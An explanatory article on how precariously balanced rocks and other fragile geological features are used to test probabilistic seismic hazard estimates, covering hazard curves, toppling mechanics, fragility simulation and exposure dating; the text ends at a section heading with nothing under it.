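# Precariously balanced rocks and other fragile geological features as evidence against high seismic hazard estimates

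## What does an unfallen rock say about earthquakes?

A precariously balanced rock is a boulder, or a stack of boulders, on a base so narrow that moderate earthquake shaking would topple it. The deserts of California and Nevada hold thousands of them, and some have stood for more than 10,000 years. Seismologists class them as fragile geological features, which are natural structures that shaking above some level would damage. Other examples are natural arches, thin-walled cavities in volcanic rock and slender cave formations. If such a feature is still intact, shaking above that level has probably not occurred at its site since it became fragile. Scientists can therefore use these features to check official estimates of earthquake hazard, which are based on records far shorter than the time the rocks have stood.

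### How seismologists estimate the hazard

Those estimates come from probabilistic seismic hazard analysis (PSHA), a method that C. Allin Cornell proposed in 1968. PSHA estimates how often shaking at a site will exceed a given level, rather than predicting the next earthquake, and takes into account every earthquake that could affect the site.

Seismologists usually describe the strength of shaking with two numbers. Peak ground acceleration (PGA) is the largest acceleration the ground reaches, in units of g, the acceleration of gravity. A profile of the seismologist James Brune in High Country News compares 0.35 g to the push felt in a sports sedan going from 0 to 60 miles an hour in eight seconds. Peak ground velocity (PGV) is the highest speed the ground reaches. Ground that moves back and forth at 1 m/s, a slow walking pace, is shaking violently. Shaking that changes direction rapidly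 can have a high PGA and a low PGV, which matters a good deal for whether a rock topples.

Baker (2015), in *Introduction to Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis*, works through a site with two faults. Fault A, 10 km away, produces a magnitude 6.5 earthquake at a rate of 0.01 a year, or once a century on average. Fault B, 20 km away, produces a magnitude 7.5 earthquake once in 500 years. (Real faults produce a range of magnitudes at a range of distances, and the full calculation runs through all of them.) The next ingredient is a ground-motion model, a formula that gives the median and spread of shaking at a site for an earthquake of given magnitude and distance. The simple model in this example gives a median PGA of 0.38 g for Fault A and 0.56 g for Fault B. From the median and the spread comes the chance that any one earthquake shakes the site harder than a chosen level. The analyst multiplies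 that chance by the yearly rate of such earthquakes and adds up the products:

Yearly rate of shaking above *x* = sum over all faults of (earthquakes per year) × (chance that one of them exceeds *x* at the site)

| | Earthquakes per year | Chance of exceeding 0.38 g | Yearly rate above 0.38 g | Chance of exceeding 1 g | Yearly rate above 1 g |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fault A | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.0050 | 0.043 | 0.00043 |
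| Fault B | 0.002 | 0.76 | 0.0015 | 0.158 | 0.00032 |
| Both | | | 0.0065 | | 0.00075 |

Repeating the sum for many levels of shaking and plotting the results gives the hazard curve, the output of a PSHA. Fault A contributes most of the hazard at low levels of shaking because it ruptures five times as often as Fault B, but above about 1.5 g Fault B contributes more.

The return period is one divided by the yearly rate. In the example, it is about 150 years for 0.38 g and about 1,300 years for 1 g. It is an average, so the actual gaps between exceedances vary. Analysts nearly always assume that earthquakes occur independently, so the chance of at least one exceedance in *t* years, at a yearly rate λ, is 1 − exp(−λ*t*). Shaking with a return period of 475 years, a common choice in engineering, therefore has a 10% chance of being exceeded in any 50 years.

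Two kinds of uncertainty enter the calculation, and PSHA treats them differently. Aleatory variability is the random scatter of shaking from one earthquake to the next, as a given model describes it. The scatter is large. In the 1999 Chi-Chi earthquake in Taiwan, instruments 1 to 3 km from the rupture recorded from 0.15 g to more than 1 g for the response of a structure that sways once a second, a standard measure of shaking. Epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty about which model is right. Two formulas may fit the same past records and still disagree about a large earthquake very close by. More knowledge could settle that disagreement, but PSHA keeps the scatter in the calculation as a property of earthquakes.

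Analysts handle epistemic uncertainty with a logic tree, whose branches are alternative models, each weighted by how strongly the analysts believe it. Suppose one branch, with weight 0.6, gives a rate of 1 in 1,000 per year for some level of shaking, and another, with weight 0.4, gives 1 in 5,000. The weighted mean is 0.00068 per year, a return period of about 1,500 years. Nearly nine tenths of that rate comes from the first branch, so a single pessimistic model can determine the mean hazard almost by itself.

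### The untested end of the curve

Ground-motion models describe the scatter with a lognormal distribution, meaning that the logarithm of the shaking follows a bell curve. Each standard deviation above the median multiplies the shaking by a fixed factor, about 1.8 in Baker's example. An earthquake on Fault A has a 50% chance of exceeding 0.38 g, 16% for 0.66 g, 2.3% for 1.2 g and 0.13% for 2.1 g. The chance keeps shrinking but never reaches zero. For stronger shaking, the same two-fault sum gives 4 g about once in 1.3 million years and 10 g about once in 2 billion, whether or not shaking that strong is believable.

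This hardly matters for most buildings, because their designers never use that part of the curve. Strasser, Bommer and Abrahamson (2004), in *The Need for Upper Bounds on Seismic Ground Motion*, say that engineers usually work with a return period of 475 years, and occasionally with periods of up to 10,000. They also found that sets of strong-motion records commonly include values three standard deviations above the median, so there is evidence for the upper part of the bell curve. Values farther out are mostly extrapolation, but some projects need them. Baker, Abrahamson and colleagues (2013), in *Use of Fragile Geologic Structures as Indicators of Unexceeded Ground Motions*, give yearly rates of one in a million for nuclear power plants and one in a billion for nuclear waste repositories. At Yucca Mountain in Nevada, the designated US repository, a 1998 PSHA extended to a yearly rate of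 one in 100 million gave a PGA of 11 g.

No instrument has run long enough to check such figures. The first strong-motion records date from the Long Beach earthquake of March 1933. A station that had operated at one site ever since would have had less than a 1% chance of recording the level of shaking expected there once every 10,000 years on average. Baker points out that hydrologists often estimate flood risk by direct observation, but seismologists do not have enough observations for that. They instead fit ground-motion models to thousands of recordings from dozens of earthquakes at many places. This helps them estimate the middle of the distribution, but it does not show how closely the scatter among those places resembles the variation in shaking at a single site over thousands of years.

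Geologists can reach further back by digging trenches across faults and dating the layers that past earthquakes offset. A trench shows when a fault slipped and by how much, but it is a poor guide to how hard the ground shook, because a fault may also creep or slip slowly. This left the hazard curve itself unvalidated. *Validation of earthquake ground-motion models in southern California* (2022) starts from the lack of any empirical method for checking the models at the timescale of rare, large earthquakes, and uses 20 balanced rocks to provide one.

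### Rocks as instruments

Most of the useful rocks in California are granite and took shape underground. Water seeped along fractures in buried bedrock and rotted the nearby minerals, leaving rounded blocks of sound rock between the fractures. Erosion later lowered the ground surface and carried the rotted material away, exposing single boulders on pedestals or piles of three or four detached boulders. Occasionally, a boulder had the right shape and position to be barely stable.

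The rock at Yucca Mountain is welded tuff, volcanic ash that fused as it cooled. It weathers very slowly and breaks along its joints into large angular blocks. In *Precarious Rocks and Seismic Shaking at Yucca Mountain, Nevada*, Brune and Whitney (2000) describe how roots and ice wedge a block away from the cliff, fine material fills the widening crack, and erosion then washes the filling out, leaving the block free-standing. They thought weak earthquakes were unlikely to help separate the blocks, because shaking only a little stronger than what first moves a block would topple it. Glaciers placed other precarious rocks, such as a group of boulders in northern New York and Vermont. Fragile-looking sandstone spires often form and wear away too fast to provide much evidence about shaking over thousands of years.

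Nathaniel Shaler, a Harvard geologist, suggested in 1890 that a standing balanced rock showed the absence of a recent strong earthquake nearby, but he had no good way to tell how long "recent" was. *Gauging Earthquake Hazards with Precariously Balanced Rocks*, a 2007 American Scientist article by Brune and two colleagues, describes how a clue to the rocks' age emerged in 1991. Brune, then at the University of Nevada, Reno, had noticed balanced rocks covered with a dark coating while looking for places to put seismometers near Yucca Mountain. At a geology meeting afterwards, he heard Charles Harrington and John Whitney explain that this coating, a mixture of clay, manganese and iron oxides called desert varnish, shows that a rock surface is thousands of years old.

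Brune and Whitney published the idea in a short abstract in 1992. Brune (1996), in *Precariously balanced rocks and ground-motion maps for Southern California*, developed it for a region with many active faults. He treated groups of balanced rocks as natural seismoscopes, simple devices that register that shaking has occurred without tracing its course. A balanced rock shows only whether shaking has been strong enough to topple it. This is coarse evidence, but the rocks had been in place on solid rock for thousands of years. Brune counted more than 50 of them in one zone near Victorville, 30 km from the San Andreas fault.

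Unfallen rocks are evidence against past strong shaking only if such shaking topples them. Brune searched near the sites of large historical earthquakes, mostly with binoculars from the road and sometimes on foot, and found no zones of precarious rocks within 15 km of where those earthquakes had released most of their energy. Brune and Whitney noted that many of these places had granite boulder fields or tuff cliffs of the kind that carry balanced rocks elsewhere, so a lack of suitable stone does not easily explain the absence. These were reconnaissance surveys, however, and the absence of balanced rocks is indirect evidence. The magnitude 7.1 Hector Mine earthquake of October 1999 provided a better test when it overturned rocks at Granite Pass, in the Mojave Desert, that Brune had already described in print. *Precarious-Rock Constraints on Ground Motion from Historic and Recent Earthquakes*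 (Brune, 2002) reports that a nearby station recorded about 0.2 g, in line with the toppling accelerations Brune had published three years before the earthquake.

### What survival can show

Suppose a probabilistic seismic hazard analysis (PSHA) estimates that shaking strong enough to topple a certain rock occurs once every 2,000 years on average, and suppose the rock has been precarious for 10,000 years. The site should then have had five such episodes on average. If they occur independently, the chance of having none is exp(−5), or about 0.7%. The rock may have survived by chance, or the estimates of its age or stability may be wrong. If neither explanation holds up, the PSHA overestimates the hazard. The full calculation uses a probability of toppling at every level of shaking instead of a single toppling level, but the reasoning is the same.

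A standing rock can show that a hazard estimate is too high, but not that it is too low. With a return period of 20,000 years, the same rock would have had a 61% chance of surviving, and with a return period of a million years, 99%. Its survival is consistent with both return periods, though they differ by a factor of fifty. An estimate that is far too low makes survival almost certain, so a surviving rock can't contradict it. Baker and colleagues call their test a "one-way comparison", meaning that it checks for a contradiction with the hazard curve, not a match. The Seismological Society of America's *Precariously Balanced Rocks in New York, Vermont Provide Limits on Earthquake Shaking* (2024) reports that five glacial boulders are generally consistent with the average shaking in the 2023 US national hazard model. This agreement gives little reason to lower the model's figures for the region,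 but it doesn't show that they are high enough.

Evidence that an estimate is too low has to come from other sources, such as features that did break. Hanks, Abrahamson and colleagues (2013), in *Extreme Ground Motions and Yucca Mountain*, cite a study in which geologists used fallen formations in caves 40 km west of the Dead Sea Transform fault to build a 185,000-year chronology of earthquakes. A fallen boulder on a hillside is harder to interpret, since erosion also brings boulders down.

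A feature's age limits the return periods it can be used to test. If analysts reject any estimate that gives the rock less than a 5% chance of survival, they can use the 10,000-year-old rock in the example to rule out return periods shorter than about 3,300 years for shaking strong enough to topple it. The same bound applies to stronger shaking, but it is a loose one, and the rock's survival cannot rule out an estimate that 1 g occurs once in 10,000 years. Testing rates of one in a million per year requires features millions of years old, which is why the 12.8-million-year-old cavities inside Yucca Mountain became important.

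This evidence does not show that strong shaking is impossible. Hanks and colleagues distinguish between unexceeded ground motions and physical limits. An unexceeded ground motion is shaking that would probably have destroyed a feature and so has probably not occurred during its fragility age, the time for which the feature has been about as easy to topple or break as it is now. Such shaking may still occur at any time. A physical limit is a level of shaking that, in their words, "cannot occur, ever" at the site, because the rock would yield first or because no fault could produce it. A feature's survival over a known period supports a claim about unexceeded ground motion, but however long it has survived, a claim about a physical limit must rest on the mechanics of rock and fault rupture.

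Hanks, Abrahamson and colleagues (2006) observed in *Report of the Workshop on Extreme Ground Motions at Yucca Mountain* that the accelerations which balanced rocks rule out for the past are smaller than many that instruments have recorded, and so are well below any likely physical limit. If shaking strong enough to topple a rock has a true return period of 20,000 years, the rock may well stand for 10,000 years, but a dam built next to it still has a 0.5% chance of being shaken that hard in the next century.

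## How hard must the ground shake to topple a rock?

Before seismologists can set a standing rock against a hazard estimate, they need its fragility, the probability that it topples as a function of the shaking it receives. The calculation starts from the rock's shape. A rock tips about a rocking point at the edge of its base, and its slenderness angle θ is the angle between the vertical and the line from that point to the centre of mass. Suppose the centre of mass lies at height *h* above the rocking point and a horizontal distance *b* inside it. When the ground accelerates sideways at *a*, the rock's inertia acts like a horizontal force *ma* at the centre of mass, which turns the rock outward with a torque *mah*. Its weight holds it down with a torque *mgb*. The rock starts to lift when the first torque exceeds the second, that is, when

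*a* > *g* × (*b*/*h*) = *g* tan θ

The mass cancels out, so a granite block and a wooden block of the same shape have the same threshold. For a uniform block 0.6 m wide and 2 m tall, *b* is 0.3 m, *h* is 1 m and the threshold is 0.30 g.

An acceleration above this static threshold would topple the block if it lasted long enough. But in an earthquake the ground pushes one way for only a fraction of a second before it reverses, and a block that has begun to lift may drop back onto its base.

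### From rocking to falling

The engineer George Housner published the standard analysis of this motion in 1963. For a uniform rectangular block that rocks without sliding, the equation of motion is

φ″ = *p*² [(*a*/*g*) cos(θ − φ) − sin(θ − φ)], with *p* = √(3*g*/4*R*)

Here φ is the angle the block has tilted, φ″ is its angular acceleration and *R* is the distance from the rocking point to the centre of mass. The first term in the brackets is the push from the ground and the second is the restoring effect of the weight, which shrinks as the block tilts. The restoring effect reaches zero at φ = θ, when the centre of mass is directly above the rocking point, and beyond that angle the weight helps topple the block. The frequency parameter *p* is lower for larger blocks, so they tip more slowly.

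Charalampakis, Tsiatas and Tsopelas (2021), in *Rocking of rigid blocks*, use conservation of energy to find which blocks fall after the ground stops moving. A block that is still tilting outward will topple if it has more kinetic energy than it needs to lift its centre of mass to the top of its arc. For a slender block, this means that its angular velocity exceeds *p*(θ − φ). Applying that criterion to a single push of constant acceleration *a* gives the shortest push that will topple a slender block from rest:

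*T* = (1/*p*) × ln[*a* / (*a* − *g* tan θ)]

The 2 m block has a *p* of about 2.65 rad/s. A block of the same shape but twice the size has the same threshold of 0.30 g, but its *p* is about 1.9 rad/s, so each push must last about 40% longer to topple it. The table also gives the ground velocity at the end of each push.

| Acceleration of the push | 2 m block: shortest push | Ground velocity reached | 4 m block: shortest push | Ground velocity reached |
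|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.33 g | 0.90 s | 2.9 m/s | 1.28 s | 4.1 m/s |
| 0.39 g | 0.55 s | 2.1 m/s | 0.78 s | 3.0 m/s |
| 0.60 g | 0.26 s | 1.5 m/s | 0.37 s | 2.2 m/s |
| 1.20 g | 0.11 s | 1.3 m/s | 0.15 s | 1.8 m/s |

A long push topples either block if the acceleration exceeds 0.30 g. For a very short jolt, the acceleration hardly matters, and the ground velocity must exceed about 1.1 m/s to topple the smaller block and 1.6 m/s to topple the larger.

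Real shaking reverses many times, so later pushes can build up the rocking or cancel it. The block also loses energy each time its base slams back down. In theory, the impact multiplies the angular velocity of a rectangular block by 1 − (3/2) sin²θ, which is 0.88 for the block in the example. More slender blocks lose less energy. Whether a block falls can depend on whether the next push arrives just before or just after an impact, and a block that falls under a recorded earthquake may stay up when the same record is played at a higher amplitude.

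### Fragility in two variables

PGA alone is a poor guide to toppling because both the strength and the length of the pushes matter. Seismologists also use the ratio PGV/PGA, which has units of time. For the constant push in the table, this ratio equals the length of the push. Shaking with a PGA of 0.4 g and a PGV of 0.2 m/s has a ratio of 0.05 s. If the PGV is 0.8 m/s instead, the ratio is 0.2 s, and the shaking is much more likely to topple a large rock.

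Purvance, Anooshehpoor and Brune (2008), in *Freestanding block overturning fragilities*, developed a formula for the PGA that will topple a block with a chosen probability, given the block's size and shape and the PGV/PGA of the shaking. They based it on simulations of blocks 0.54 to 3.6 m tall, with heights 2.1 to 6.6 times their widths, under random shaking that resembled earthquakes. The formula can also use the response of a structure that sways once every one or two seconds in place of PGV, since this response also reflects the length of the main pulse.

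Anooshehpoor, Purvance and colleagues (2006), in *Precarious Rock Methodology for Seismic Hazard*, tested earlier predictions of this kind on a large shake table at the University of Nevada, Reno. They used more than two dozen objects between 20 and 120 cm tall, including wooden, aluminium and granite blocks, steel I-beams and three granite boulders. Grip tape or roughened concrete kept the objects from sliding. The table played ten motions along one horizontal axis: seven recordings from five earthquakes and three artificial motions. The team started each run at a PGA of 0.1 g, too low to rock even the most slender object, and raised it in steps of 0.025 g. They removed an object only after it had fallen three times in a row, because a first fall did not guarantee another at the next level.

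The predictions agreed well with the results for the I-beams, which have sharp, simple edges, and somewhat less well with those for the smallest blocks. Wooden and aluminium blocks of identical shape fell at nearly the same levels of shaking. The PGA needed to topple an object varied much more among motions with a low PGV/PGA, as the theory suggests, because PGA is a poor measure of how fast the ground moves during a brief jolt. The three boulders, the objects most like real balanced rocks, fell at lower accelerations than the model predicted.

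PGA and PGV/PGA may not be the best pair of measures. The Southern California Earthquake Center's *Impact of Contact and Interface Modeling on Precarious Rock Fragilities* (2023) recommends pairing PGA with cumulative absolute velocity, which adds up the size of the acceleration over the whole record. A long earthquake with many moderate pulses scores higher on that measure than a short one with the same peak acceleration.

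### Measuring a rock in the field

A field crew can measure the static threshold by pulling a rock sideways at the height of its centre of mass. The force peaks just before the rock begins to tilt, and the peak divided by the rock's weight is tan θ. The crew can find the weight from the same test, because the force needed to hold a slender rock decreases almost linearly with the tilt angle, and the slope of that line gives the weight. Anooshehpoor and colleagues measured their three boulders this way with a winch, a load cell and an inclinometer.

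Anooshehpoor and colleagues also pulled on four precarious rocks near Yucca Mountain. They only measured the angles of a fifth, because pulling on it would have toppled it. The static thresholds ranged from 0.07 g to 0.38 g. Based on earlier experiments, they estimated that toppling the rocks in real shaking would take roughly 30% more acceleration, or 0.09 g to 0.49 g. A flat 30% is a crude allowance, because in the table above a single push 30% over the threshold topples the 2 m block only if it lasts more than half a second, and most of the strongest pulses in an earthquake are shorter than that. One measurement was also doubtful because the team stopped at the first peak in the force without learning whether a second, higher one would follow. That rock stood over six feet above the ground on a steep slope, and site safety rules prohibited watching the test from the foot of its pedestal.

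Pulling is slow and puts the rock at risk, so most recent work measures the shape without touching it. In *3-D Reconstructions and Numerical Simulations of Precarious Rocks in Southern California*, Wittich, Hutchinson and colleagues (2018) compared lidar with structure-from-motion on rocks near Jacumba, east of San Diego. Lidar measures distances with a laser, and the team scanned each rock from six or seven positions, at 15 to 20 minutes a scan. In structure-from-motion, software matches features in overlapping photographs, some taken from a drone, and computes a three-dimensional shape. For one rock, the two methods gave 2.4 million and 2.7 million points and differed in scale by less than 1%. The photographs covered the top of the rock and the edge of its base better, because a camera could reach positions that the lidar tripod could not. From the complete surface, and assuming uniform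 density, the team could calculate the centre of mass, and from that the slenderness angle and *R* for each rocking point.

Neither method can capture the contact surface hidden under the rock, so Wittich and colleagues traced its visible outline by hand and interpolated the rest. Newer software can automate more of the mapping across whole fields of rocks. *Integrated Mapping and Physics-Engine-Based Fragility Modeling of Precariously Balanced Rocks* (Chen, Arrowsmith and colleagues, 2026) combines drone photographs with drone and handheld lidar from Arizona and the southern Sierra Nevada to find free-standing rocks automatically and separate them from their pedestals in the data. A user still has to mark some of the places where rock and pedestal meet, or the software may treat the two as one object.

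### What lies under the rock

The hidden surface matters because a natural rock seldom rests on two clean edges. It may sit on a small bump inside the edge and pivot on that first. By the time the outer edge touches down, the rock is already leaning and needs less force to topple. In the pulling tests on the three boulders, this lowered the effective slenderness angle by 20% to 30% compared with a sharp-edged rock of the same outline. When Anooshehpoor and colleagues put the lower values into the model, its predictions moved closer to the shake-table results. Purvance and colleagues also found that a rock with several rocking points topples much like a more slender block with a simple base.

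Wittich and colleagues calculated how a typical balanced rock would respond to simple pulses of shaking if a bump less than 2 mm high gave it a third rocking point. The rock toppled across a much wider range of amplitudes and frequencies than it did with two rocking points. Two millimetres is near the limit of what their surveys could resolve.

Saifullah and Wittich (2023), in *Uncertainty in overturning of precariously balanced rocks due to basal contact*, tested a granite rock on a shake table with different degrees of contact beneath it and found that a small change in the contact could make the rock substantially more stable. When they repeated tests, the shaking needed to topple the rock varied by up to nearly 50% in either direction, and even a perfect survey would not remove that variation.

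If the coefficient of friction between the rock and its pedestal is less than tan θ, the rock slides before it can tip, which may keep it from toppling. The standard equation assumes no sliding. Rock type may also matter, even though wood and aluminium behaved alike in Reno. Saifullah and Wittich (2022), in *Impact of Rock Material on Precarious Rock Fragilities*, ran hundreds of tests on a granite and a limestone specimen under the same motions and identified the material as another source of uncertainty.

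Stacked boulders are even harder to model. In a stack of two, the upper block can rock alone, both can rock as one body, or each can rock separately, in the same or opposite directions. Each pattern has its own equations, and the stack can switch between patterns during an earthquake.

Most of these calculations also treat the rock as a flat shape that tilts back and forth in a single plane. Li and Shi (2008), in *Response of 3D Free Axisymmetrical Rigid Objects under Seismic Excitations*, compared two- and three-dimensional models of a cylinder. For simple pulses, the two models had nearly the same minimum toppling acceleration except at a few frequencies, but their responses differed clearly under a recording of the 1940 Imperial Valley earthquake. Chen, Arrowsmith and colleagues (2024), in *Virtual Shake Robot*, found that a rock's fragility also depends on the direction of shaking and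 on any support the pedestal gives its sides.

### Simulating the fall

Computer simulation can include the full shape of a rock. The established approach is the discrete element method, which treats the rock and pedestal as rigid bodies and calculates the forces at every point where they touch. This takes a lot of computation because the time steps must be very small and a rough rock has many points of contact. Physics engines, the software that moves objects in robotics simulators, reduce the computation by applying a correcting impulse when two bodies begin to overlap, instead of following the contact force as it builds up.

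In *Fragility Modeling of Precariously Balanced Rocks*, Chen, Mahalle and colleagues (2026) tested whether the shortcut reduces accuracy. They used existing shake-table results for a natural rock, 0.8 m tall and 353.8 kg, on a concrete pedestal. The table had shaken it along one axis with 582 recorded earthquake motions, scaled to cover a wide range of PGA and PGV/PGA. The team built a digital model of the rock from a lidar scan and ran all 582 motions in the physics engine. They then adjusted five contact settings (sliding friction, friction against twisting, bounciness, stiffness and damping) one at a time until the simulated falls matched the real ones as closely as possible.

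The tuned engine predicted the right outcome for 88% of the motions, against 87% for the discrete element method. Of the falls it predicted, 87% had happened, and it predicted 85% of the falls that did happen. Its errors clustered near the boundary between standing and falling, where it predicted falls that had not occurred at low PGA and missed some real falls at low PGV/PGA. Across the 15 motions timed on both the natural rock and a simple block, the engine was between 250 and about 11,000 times as fast as the discrete element method. One motion from the 1992 Landers earthquake took 13 hours with the discrete element method and 4.3 seconds with the engine.

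The speed let Chen and colleagues vary each contact setting and rerun the whole set of motions. For each value, they fitted a logistic curve, an S-shaped function that turns PGA and PGV/PGA into a probability of toppling, and marked where the probability reached 95%. Sliding friction had the clearest effect: higher friction moved the 95% line towards weaker shaking, because a rock that cannot slide tips back and forth instead. Bounciness and twisting friction made little difference, while stiffness and damping moved the line in no consistent direction.

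Chen and colleagues tuned and scored the engine on the same 582 motions, so the 88% shows how well it can fit this rock and is weaker evidence of how well it would predict another. However, the discrete element settings were also the best-scoring ones for that rock. The engine's tuned settings may not work for other rocks. The best value for bounciness was 0.12, while experiments on rocking structures often give 0.5 to 0.8. Slight crushing of the rough contact could explain the difference, but the settings are partly numerical controls with no exact physical counterpart.

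McPhillips and Chen (2026) presented a broader test, *Validating Physics-engine Simulations of Precariously Balanced Rocks for Hazards Applications*, at a conference in April 2026. They simulated 312 shake-table tests from a 2018 study in which five concrete blocks were shaken with scaled motions from six earthquakes. In 75% of cases, the simulation matched the experiment on whether the block fell. Most mismatches occurred at levels of shaking where published fragility models give an intermediate chance of toppling.

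Some disagreement between simulations and experiments is unavoidable. If a block has an even chance of falling, two runs of the same experiment would agree only half the time, and no simulation could do better on average. But an intermediate probability in a fragility model also reflects differences between motions with the same PGA and PGV/PGA. A simulation that uses the actual motion should be able to predict part of that variation, so chance cannot explain all the mismatches.

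For hazard work, a rocking model must correctly predict the proportion of earthquakes that topple a rock, which is easier than predicting the outcome of each one. Bachmann, Strand and colleagues (2018), in *Is rocking motion predictable?*, compared experiments and calculations for sets of similar ground motions. Rocking models have often predicted the response to a single motion poorly, but Housner's simple model reproduced the statistics of the response over the sets. They tested a rigid body, so the result does not show how well the model would work for a rough boulder whose base is hidden.

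### How much the uncertainty matters

The effect of an error in fragility depends on how steeply the hazard curve falls. Suppose a rock that seismologists expect to topple at 0.30 g really needs 0.45 g, an error of the size that Saifullah and Wittich saw between repeated tests. On the hazard curve for Baker's two-fault site, the yearly rate falls by nearly 40% between those levels, from about 0.0083 to 0.0051. If the rock had been expected to meet five toppling episodes, the corrected number would be about three, and its chance of surviving would rise from 0.7% to nearly 5%. The same proportional error matters more between 1 g and 1.5 g, where the curve is steeper and the rate drops by a factor of more than four.

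Ignoring sliding, or a broader contact hidden under the rock, makes a model more fragile than the real rock and so overstates the case against a hazard estimate. Ignoring extra rocking points is a safer mistake for anyone arguing that the estimate is too high, because it makes the model too sturdy and understates that case. Random variation between repeated tests is easier to handle, because a fragility curve can include it as a gradual rise in the probability of toppling. An error in the shape of one rock's base shifts its whole curve and stays the same in every earthquake the rock is supposed to have survived, apart from the changes that erosion makes over thousands of years.

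## How long has a rock been easy to topple?

A standing rock is evidence only about the time in which it has been fragile. If the 10,000-year-old rock in the earlier example became fragile only 1,000 years ago, then shaking strong enough to topple it could have a return period as short as about 330 years, rather than 3,300, without contradicting the evidence.

A balanced rock has several ages, and geologists can easily measure the wrong one. The top of a Californian granite boulder emerges when the soil and rotted rock above it wash away. The ground may take thousands of years more to drop below the boulder's base, leaving it free on its pedestal. Weathering may then narrow the base, or a block that propped the boulder up may fall away, until it is about as easy to topple as it is today. The fragility age is the time since the boulder reached that state. Dating methods measure how long a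 patch of rock surface has been exposed, so geologists have to infer the fragility age from that.

### Counting atoms made by cosmic rays

Cosmic rays, fast particles from space, break apart some of the atoms in exposed rock. In quartz they turn a little of the oxygen into beryllium-10, and in feldspar they make chlorine-36, mainly from potassium and calcium. Geologists have measured these production rates on surfaces of known age. The rays produce about four atoms of beryllium-10 a year in each gram of quartz at sea level, and more on mountains, where less air blocks them.

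For *Earthquake Hazard Uncertainties Improved Using Precariously Balanced Rocks* (2020), Rood, Rood and colleagues chiselled off about a kilogram of rock per sample, crushed it, and used acid to clean the quartz of beryllium-10 that had formed in the atmosphere. They then added a known amount of ordinary beryllium-9 and measured the ratio of the two isotopes in an accelerator mass spectrometer, which separates atoms by mass.

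*Age constraints on unstable landforms at a near-fault site in Central Otago* (Stirling, Zondervan and colleagues, 2009) reports 623,000 atoms of beryllium-10 per gram of quartz at the top of a balanced rock near Clyde, New Zealand, and a calculated production rate of about 8.6 atoms per gram a year, averaged over the thickness of the sample. Dividing the concentration by the rate gives 72,000 years, and allowing for radioactive decay raises this to 74,000.

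That age assumes that the surface has not worn away. Cosmic rays lose about 63% of their strength in every 60 cm of rock, so erosion keeps uncovering rock that used to be deeper and contains fewer atoms. For a surface that erodes steadily, the number of atoms per gram is

*N* = *P* / (λ + ε/*L*) × [1 − exp(−(λ + ε/*L*)*t*)]

Here *P* is the production rate, λ is the decay constant of beryllium-10 (about 5 × 10⁻⁷ per year), ε is the erosion rate, *L* is 60 cm and *t* is the exposure time. One measurement of *N* cannot determine both ε and *t*. The count from Clyde fits 74,000 years of exposure without erosion, but it also fits unlimited exposure with 7.9 mm of erosion every thousand years.

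Wildfire is one cause of such losses in southern California. Kendrick, Partin and Graham (2016), in *Granitic Boulder Erosion Caused by Chaparral Wildfire*, measured three boulders after a 2006 fire and found that 7% to 55% of their surfaces had flaked off or were about to. Averaged over each boulder, the loss was 0.7 to 12.3 mm. One such fire barely changes a boulder's estimated age, but fires return to this shrubland about every 50 years. Losing even 0.7 mm per fire would remove 14 mm every thousand years, and a surface that wore away at that rate for 20,000 years would appear about 16,000 years old. Kendrick and colleagues doubted that losses at the upper end of their range could continue for long.

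### Varnish and ice

Geologists can also date a rock's surface from its desert varnish, the dark coating that Brune noticed near Yucca Mountain. Varnish grows very slowly, in layers whose chemistry depends on the climate. Layers from wet periods contain more manganese and look black under a microscope, while those from dry periods look orange or yellow. Geologists match the layers on a rock with a sequence from dated surfaces in the same region. The oldest layer gives a minimum age for the surface, because varnish starts to grow only after the surface is exposed and may later flake off and regrow.

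In *Dating previously balanced rocks in seismically active parts of California and Nevada*, Bell, Brune and colleagues (1998) used varnish for minimum ages and chlorine-36 for maximum ages. They concluded that all their precarious rocks were more than 10,500 years old and that some might be much older. But these limits apply to the age of a rock's surface. Varnish on top of a boulder may have started growing while soil still supported the base, so it sets no minimum for the fragility age. In *Testing seismic hazard models with Be-10 exposure ages for precariously balanced rocks*, Rood, Anooshehpoor and colleagues (2012) also criticised the early cosmic-ray ages for ignoring how the rocks had emerged and how much radiation their surroundings had blocked.

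Boulders that glaciers left perched are simpler to date, because they cannot have balanced in their present positions before the ice melted. According to the Seismological Society of America, the ice around the New York and Vermont boulders retreated 15,000 to 13,000 years ago. *Studies of Fragile Geologic Features in Central New England, USA* (Stirling and Pratt, 2024) gives 21,000 to 15,000 years ago for boulders in Massachusetts, New Hampshire and western Maine.

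These dates are maximum fragility ages, since sediment may have supported a boulder for some time after the ice retreated. Heyman, Stroeven and colleagues (2011), in *Too young or too old*, compiled exposure ages for glacial boulders around the world and found that incomplete exposure often makes the ages younger than the ice retreat. Late removal of sediment is less of a concern for a boulder on bare, ice-scoured rock.

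### Following a rock out of the ground

Some cosmic rays pass through soil, so a boulder begins to collect beryllium-10 while it is still buried. *Exposure dating of precariously balanced rocks* (Balco, Purvance and Rood, 2011) describes a method that corrects for this using samples from several heights.

A simplified example shows why the height of a sample matters. If the ground around a 2 m boulder drops by 10 cm every thousand years, and soil blocks cosmic rays as well as rock does, each point on the boulder emerges with as many atoms as 6,000 years of full exposure would have produced (60 cm divided by the rate of lowering).

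| Point on the boulder | Years since it emerged | Apparent exposure age |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 30,000 | 36,000 |
| Halfway down | 20,000 | 26,000 |
| Base | 10,000 | 16,000 |

The geologist can measure only the values in the last column. The apparent age falls by 10,000 years per metre, which gives the rate of lowering and, from that, the 6,000-year excess. Subtracting this excess from the apparent age of the base gives 10,000 years. A geologist who sampled only the top would have overestimated the time since the base emerged by a factor of more than three.

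The ground does not drop so evenly, and a boulder shields its own sides and pedestal. Balco and colleagues therefore used a forward model, which starts from an assumed history and calculates how many atoms each sampled point should have accumulated before, during and after the rock emerged. They adjusted the rate and timing of emergence until the calculated numbers fitted the measured ones. They calculated the shielding from a three-dimensional model of the rock, built from photographs. They found that the base of a rock at Grass Valley in southern California emerged 18,700 ± 2,600 years ago.

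Evidence from other rocks also supports gradual emergence. *Precariously Balanced Rock (PBR) Exhumation and Exposure Age Constraints for Seismic Hazard* reports a pilot study of ten samples from six balanced rocks along 110 km of the San Andreas fault. The pedestals consistently had younger apparent ages than the rocks on top of them. Preliminary exposure times were 16,000 to 23,000 years, assuming the rocks emerged quickly.

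Balco and colleagues treat a rock as fragile from the moment the contact with its pedestal emerges from the soil. If the contact narrowed substantially after that, the rock has been fragile for less time than their model gives.

### Seven rocks on the California coast

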